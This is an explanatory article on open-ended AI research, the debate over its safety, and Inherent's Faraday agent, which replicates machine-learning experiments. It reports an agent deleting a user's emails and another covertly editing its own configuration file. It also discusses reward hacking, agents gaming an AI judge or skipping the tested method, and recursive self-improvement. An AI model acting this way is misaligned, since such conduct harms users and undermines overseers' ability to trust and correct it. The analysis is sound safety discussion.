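The first worry is dual use, since a system that keeps inventing things may invent something people can use to cause harm. The danger grows if the system can act on its discoveries immediately. It might also pursue the wrong goal, or follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. Hughes and his co-authors hope that methods for limiting the side effects of exploration in reinforcement learning will help.

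People also need to understand what the system produces in order to oversee it. Researchers could try to interpret its workings from outside, but they would have to keep up as it grew more complex. They could instead design it to explain itself or teach its users.

Even with that understanding, people may struggle to guide a system that has no clear objective to adjust and is unpredictable by design. Without guidance, it might work on obscure theorems or useless proteins. The paper therefore calls for systems that people can direct and that also draw attention to important results nobody asked for.

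Society also has to adapt. Governments may need to change rules quickly when new abilities appear, without acting hastily or waiting so long that harmful technologies become entrenched. Finally, parts that are safe on their own may interact badly. Two open-ended systems could even halt each other's progress and leave people unable to respond to new problems. Because nobody can foresee all such failures, the paper calls for safety measures that improve in response to them.

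The paper claims that a system people can no longer understand is no longer open-ended to them. This follows from the definition, because people who cannot learn from the artifacts will not get better at predicting them. The claim gives developers who want open-ended systems a reason to keep those systems understandable. However, an incomprehensible system is not safe just because it no longer counts as open-ended, since it keeps its abilities and can go on acting.

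Meeting the definition doesn't guarantee safety either. A system that taught people to make ever deadlier pathogens could be both novel and learnable. People could also fall further behind a system that remained open-ended to them. Suppose that after seeing $t$ artifacts, their error in predicting artifact $T$ is $T - t/2$, which satisfies both conditions. Each artifact they see helps them predict later ones, but their error for the next artifact still grows, from 6 after 10 artifacts to 51 after 100.

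### The objection from unpredictability

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the 2024 definition and base an objection on it. If novelty means that some later artifact will always be harder to predict, then unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended, and engineers cannot remove it as they would a fault. Passing a safety test today may therefore be weak evidence about what the system will produce next year, so checks have to continue for as long as it runs. Sheth and her colleagues want safety work to come first, whereas Hughes and his co-authors want it to happen alongside development.

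The first step of their argument is sound, but it concerns an observer who stops learning. Learnability means that someone who keeps watching will make better predictions, though the $T - t/2$ example shows that these may still not be good enough. The argument also needs a further step to get from unpredictable artifacts to unpredictable harm. A spectator may be unable to predict AlphaGo's next move and still be confident that it will win and that nobody will get hurt. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, saying that their account of failing alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

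They also contrast open-ended AI with systems that pursue a fixed objective, which they consider easier to predict. But the 2024 paper treats AlphaGo, whose fixed objective is to win, as a leading example of open-endedness. The contrast applies to some open-ended systems but is not part of the definition both papers use.

Their examples come from agents already in use. One agent, built with the OpenClaw software, began deleting a user's emails after it condensed its memory to save space and lost an instruction to ask for confirmation first. Another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. These incidents are good evidence that long-running agents can drift from their instructions, but weaker evidence about open-endedness, because lost instructions and excessive permissions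 can cause trouble even in an agent that never invents anything.

### Raising children within a culture

Hughes returned to the question in a talk at the Research and Applied AI Summit in London on 13 June 2025. According to Air Street Press's write-up, *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he proposed a "Popperian AI", named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances through attempts to refute theories. Language models would propose theories that experiments could refute, write the experiments and use the results to improve themselves. He cited the Donor Game as evidence that these models can vary and develop strategies.

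He then compared safe self-improvement to bringing up children. In Air Street Press's wording, people are not afraid of raising children because "we've wrapped superintelligence (read: our kids) in culture". Education, institutions and norms already help each generation build on the last without disaster, so open-ended AI embedded in human culture might be safer than AI developed in isolation. The 2024 paper had made a similar comparison with how societies develop norms to govern increasingly capable people.

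The analogy is a useful argument against relying on a single test before release. Parents teach and correct a child for years, and schools, employers and courts continue the work. Sheth and colleagues also want oversight to continue throughout a system's life.

But the analogy assumes much that researchers have yet to achieve. Children begin weaker than the adults around them and take years to grow up. They share human needs and emotions, they cannot copy themselves, and no child becomes more capable than everyone else combined. An AI that improves itself might differ in all these ways, and it could change faster than institutions that evolved over generations. Culture also does not always make people behave well, and in the Donor Game only some groups of agents became more cooperative over generations.

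Air Street Press adds that the approach needs visibility, control and aligned incentives, "none of which are guaranteed today". It is unclear whether that caveat came from Hughes or the writer. Visibility and control are close to human understanding and guidance, which Hughes and his co-authors had listed as unsolved problems a year earlier. The analogy therefore depends on solving those problems first.

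## Leaving Google DeepMind and founding Inherent

Hughes left Google DeepMind between June 2025, when Air Street Press's speaker profile still listed him as an employee, and 28 February 2026, when his personal website referred to the job in the past tense.

On his website, Hughes lists co-leading the AI Scientist team as his most recent work at DeepMind. An AI scientist is an AI agent that carries out research, from hypothesis to experiment and analysis. The Foresight Institute's biography of him uses nearly the same wording, so Hughes is probably the only source for the team. He doesn't name his co-leader or anything the team produced, and he gives no dates. The June 2025 speaker profile doesn't mention the team and describes his recent work as building agents that cooperate with unfamiliar people and machines. He may have started co-leading the team later, or the profile may have been incomplete.

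### The launch of Inherent

Inherent made its public debut in late May 2026 with $50 million of seed funding led by the venture capital firms Index Ventures and Radical Ventures. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) names Hughes and three others as co-founders. Tantum Collins worked with Hughes on cooperative AI at DeepMind before working on AI policy in the Biden White House. Louis Kirsch, also from DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research*, before joining Inherent. Kaloyan Aleksiev came from Microsoft and the AI company Reka AI. Matt Clifford, formerly the British government's adviser on AI, advises the company.

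The founders say they want to build a system that works out which scientific questions are worth asking. They call it Faraday, after the physicist Michael Faraday. It is meant to pair human researchers with self-improving AI agents, an approach the company calls "AI-native science". The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must consider its effect on society as well as its shareholders' returns, but this duty doesn't specify how much weight to give that effect.

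Index Ventures expects such science to be "messier, less legible, but capable of exceptional outcomes", according to UKTN's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with £40m raise*. The investor's description fits badly with Hughes's 2024 paper on open-endedness, according to which people must be able to understand a system's discoveries in order to oversee it.

Inherent's first published result, in August 2026, was more modest than the launch suggested. Faraday, as Falck and colleagues describe it, repeats other people's published experiments rather than choosing its own questions.

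### Turning papers into tasks

Replication is hard because a paper leaves out most of the work behind it, including the failed attempts and many of the settings. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess what is missing and test those guesses. Falck and colleagues think this is good practice for original research, much as many human researchers start by reproducing known results.

They started with 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science, dated 1990 to 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the results figures and blanked them out one at a time, and the researchers checked every task by hand. This produced 310 tasks, which they call Replica. They trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and held back 68 from papers that apply AI to fields such as chemistry, materials science and weather forecasting.

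For each task, the agent gets the figure's caption, the paper with the figure removed, internet access, 60 minutes and one-seventh of an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. It has to run the experiment and submit a plot and a write-up. It may not download the original paper, use code written for that paper or invent data. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent often has to decide what it can scale down without defeating the experiment's purpose.

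### Grading and training

AlphaProof could learn from proofs that a computer had checked, but no program can simply verify that a replication is good. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 write a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for each task, without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, then acts as judge. It has ten minutes to inspect an attempt, and can rerun the code and compare the plot with the original. It gives five scores between 0 and 1, for:

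- how closely the plot resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements the method in the paper
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
- whether the agent followed the rules and avoided cheating.

The score for the attempt is the average of the five. In one task, for example, the missing figure has ten panels, each of which should show a similar U-shaped curve. An agent that produces all ten gets full marks for supporting the claim. It gets about half if only some panels show the shape, and nothing if the curves are flat and it doesn't report that they contradict the paper.

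The model they trained was Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available language model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They call the trained version Faraday. It plans the research and interprets the results, but its instructions tell it to leave all the programming to Codex. An outside estimate puts GPT-5.5, the model inside Codex, at 5 trillion parameters, about 185 times Faraday's size. (Inherent's web summary by Falck and colleagues calls the gap "several orders of magnitude", but on this estimate it is a little over two.)

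At each training step, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The training algorithm compares an attempt's score $r_i$ with the average of the other seven at the same task:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If an attempt scores 0.7 and the others average 0.5, its advantage $A_i$ is 0.2, and training makes the choices in it more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely.

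An attempt can contain a good plan and a lot of routine file-reading, and it makes little sense to give both the same credit. The judge therefore also assigns each turn $k$ a weight $w_k$, which multiplies the advantage for that turn. If $n_k$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the turn, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_k w_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

so that they move credit around without changing the total. Suppose a planning turn has 100 tokens, a file-reading turn has 300, and the judge considers each planning token three times as important. The weights are then 2 and 2/3, since 2 × 100 + 2/3 × 300 = 400.

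When the researchers removed these weights late in training, Faraday's performance collapsed after about 50 steps. They had introduced the weights only at step 491 of 659, when they also began averaging three judgements per attempt. For most of the steps before that, Codex used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the time limit was 30 minutes. A version of the model trained without the coding agent performed worse, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

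### Results

Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks. Its average held-out score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Claude and GPT-5.5 ran in their makers' own coding software with the same time and hardware as Faraday, and each agent made eight attempts per task.

The 60% is more informative because Faraday had already practised on the training tasks, roughly 27 times each if every step used ten of them. Three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time, so 60% is a clear lead, although the average margin is modest. The lead seems to come from the training rather than from combining two models, because the Qwen model had the same access to Codex before training and scored lowest of all the agents.

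Falck and colleagues examined the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest. One task was to show that a type of neural network can learn precise timing. When the network failed to learn, Codex started to set its connections by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. Another task came from the paper on Voyager, the *Minecraft* agent that builds up a library of skills. Faraday had its agent learn the skills, whereas Claude supplied a ready-made library and so skipped what the experiment was meant to test. These cases illustrate better replications but don't show how often Faraday produces them.

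The researchers also asked authors from four of the original papers for comments. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", while others complained of a problem that was "probably too easy" and of "unnecessarily convoluted code".

### How far the scores can be trusted

Inherent built the benchmark. GPT-5.5 was the judge, a tool Faraday used, and one of the baselines Faraday was compared with. If GPT-5.5 scores its own output more highly, that should help both Faraday and the GPT-5.5 baseline, so it does not obviously explain Faraday's lead over that baseline. It could explain part of Faraday's lead over Claude.

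A larger concern is that Faraday, unlike its rivals, spent hundreds of training steps learning to earn high scores from this judge. It never saw the rubrics, but it could still have learned what the judge tends to reward. To test whether better instructions would close the gap, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final prompt brought no meaningful improvement, so GPT-5.5 probably wasn't just missing advice about what scores well. Faraday could still have learned preferences that are hard to put into a prompt, and testing for that would require a different judge.

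The human study is the best check available. Twenty experts, all with PhDs or working towards them, ranked attempts without knowing which model had made them. Their 117 rankings come from two studies with different purposes.

In the first, 19 people ranked attempts at ten tasks on which the rubric judge disagreed strongly with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, which could be chance (p = 0.109). The researchers also measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement with people was 0.19 for the rubric judge and 0.15 for the simpler judge. A tau of 0.19 means agreeing on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. People agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.30, so these attempts were hard to rank, and agreement may be better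 on less disputed tasks. Still, the paper's claim that the judge "reliably captures human taste" is too strong. There is better evidence that the judge is consistent, since averaging three of its scores removed as much noise as averaging eight from the simpler judge, but this doesn't show that its rankings are right.

The second study compared Faraday with Claude and GPT-5.5, using only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both. In 41 rankings, people preferred Faraday to Claude 80% of the time and to GPT-5.5 88% of the time, and ranked it above both 71% of the time. People therefore usually agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large lead. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether people would prefer Faraday on a random task, and they call for a larger study to find out.

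The comparison is also out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The researchers used the newer Claude Opus 5 for part of their own analysis. They hope Faraday can keep up by directing newer coding agents, and they report that a partly trained version did better on the held-out tasks when they replaced GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.5. This shows that Faraday can use a stronger tool without retraining, but not that it would still add anything to a much stronger one.

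### From replication to new research

Two further experiments tested Faraday beyond its training. In one, it had up to eight hours and eight powerful GPUs to repeat experiments at full scale. It outscored Claude on five of eight tasks, but each task was attempted only once, which is too few attempts to support a firm conclusion.

In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 altered ten papers to make 20 imaginary replication tasks. Half kept a paper's claim but changed the data or setting, and half changed the claim, usually to its opposite. One of the papers, which Hughes co-wrote, found that agents learn to communicate usefully when rewarded for influencing one another. In the altered version, the reward makes no difference. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks, and the researchers conclude that "in a weak sense" it also innovates better.

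The tasks with reversed claims make that hard to interpret. If the original finding was right, an honest experiment should not support the reversed claim, yet part of the score is for supporting it. The rubrics can also give an agent credit for admitting a mismatch, so a high score might reflect either honesty or a setup that produced the requested answer. Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked the judge against human graders on these tasks.

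The most obvious use of Faraday is to find published results that don't hold up, but for now its failure to replicate a result is weak evidence against a paper. The researchers chose respected, highly cited papers, so Faraday had little practice with false claims. It also failed to replicate several results that they are confident are sound. They write that a larger set of tasks would need judges that recognise when a result can't be replicated and agents that report it honestly.

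### Safety and self-improvement

In its web summary, Inherent promises to discover new knowledge "while firmly keeping humans in the loop", but it doesn't specify which decisions people would make or how they could stop an agent. The published experiments don't test human oversight, since the researchers instructed Faraday to keep working on its own until the task was done, without asking for clarification. As precautions, they chose computer-based tasks they considered unlikely to cause harm, limited Faraday's time and computing power, and gave it no laboratory equipment.

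There is more evidence on scalable oversight, the problem of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Falck and colleagues present Faraday as a success because a small model directed a much larger one and improved its work. People can also read Faraday's reasoning, whereas OpenAI does not reveal all of GPT-5.5's. But Codex was cooperative, and the team did not test Faraday with a coding agent that hides its mistakes or works against its instructions, which a supervisor also has to catch.

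Their evidence on reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) is mixed. They suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards gives an agent a less fixed target to exploit than an automatic test does. They also write that Faraday acts with greater "rigour and faithfulness" than the leading agents. On the training tasks, however, it only matched Claude on scientific integrity and on following the paper's method, and its advantage was in the other scores. They write that it "remains to be seen" whether this kind of training reduces reward hacking.

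Self-improvement is central to the company's plans. In one job advert, Inherent describes rebuilding AI research so that "our own agents accelerate their own creation". In another, it calls the speed of work on "recursively self-improving agents" (agents that help build better versions of themselves) "the whole game". The August summary presents this as already happening, with Faraday's improvements said to "compound through the entire company".

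Neither the summary nor the paper includes a measurement of that effect. The researchers designed Faraday's tasks and training themselves, and its network stays fixed while it works. Its ability to repeat machine-learning experiments could plausibly speed up their research. Inherent could test this by comparing how quickly its staff complete similar projects with and without Faraday.
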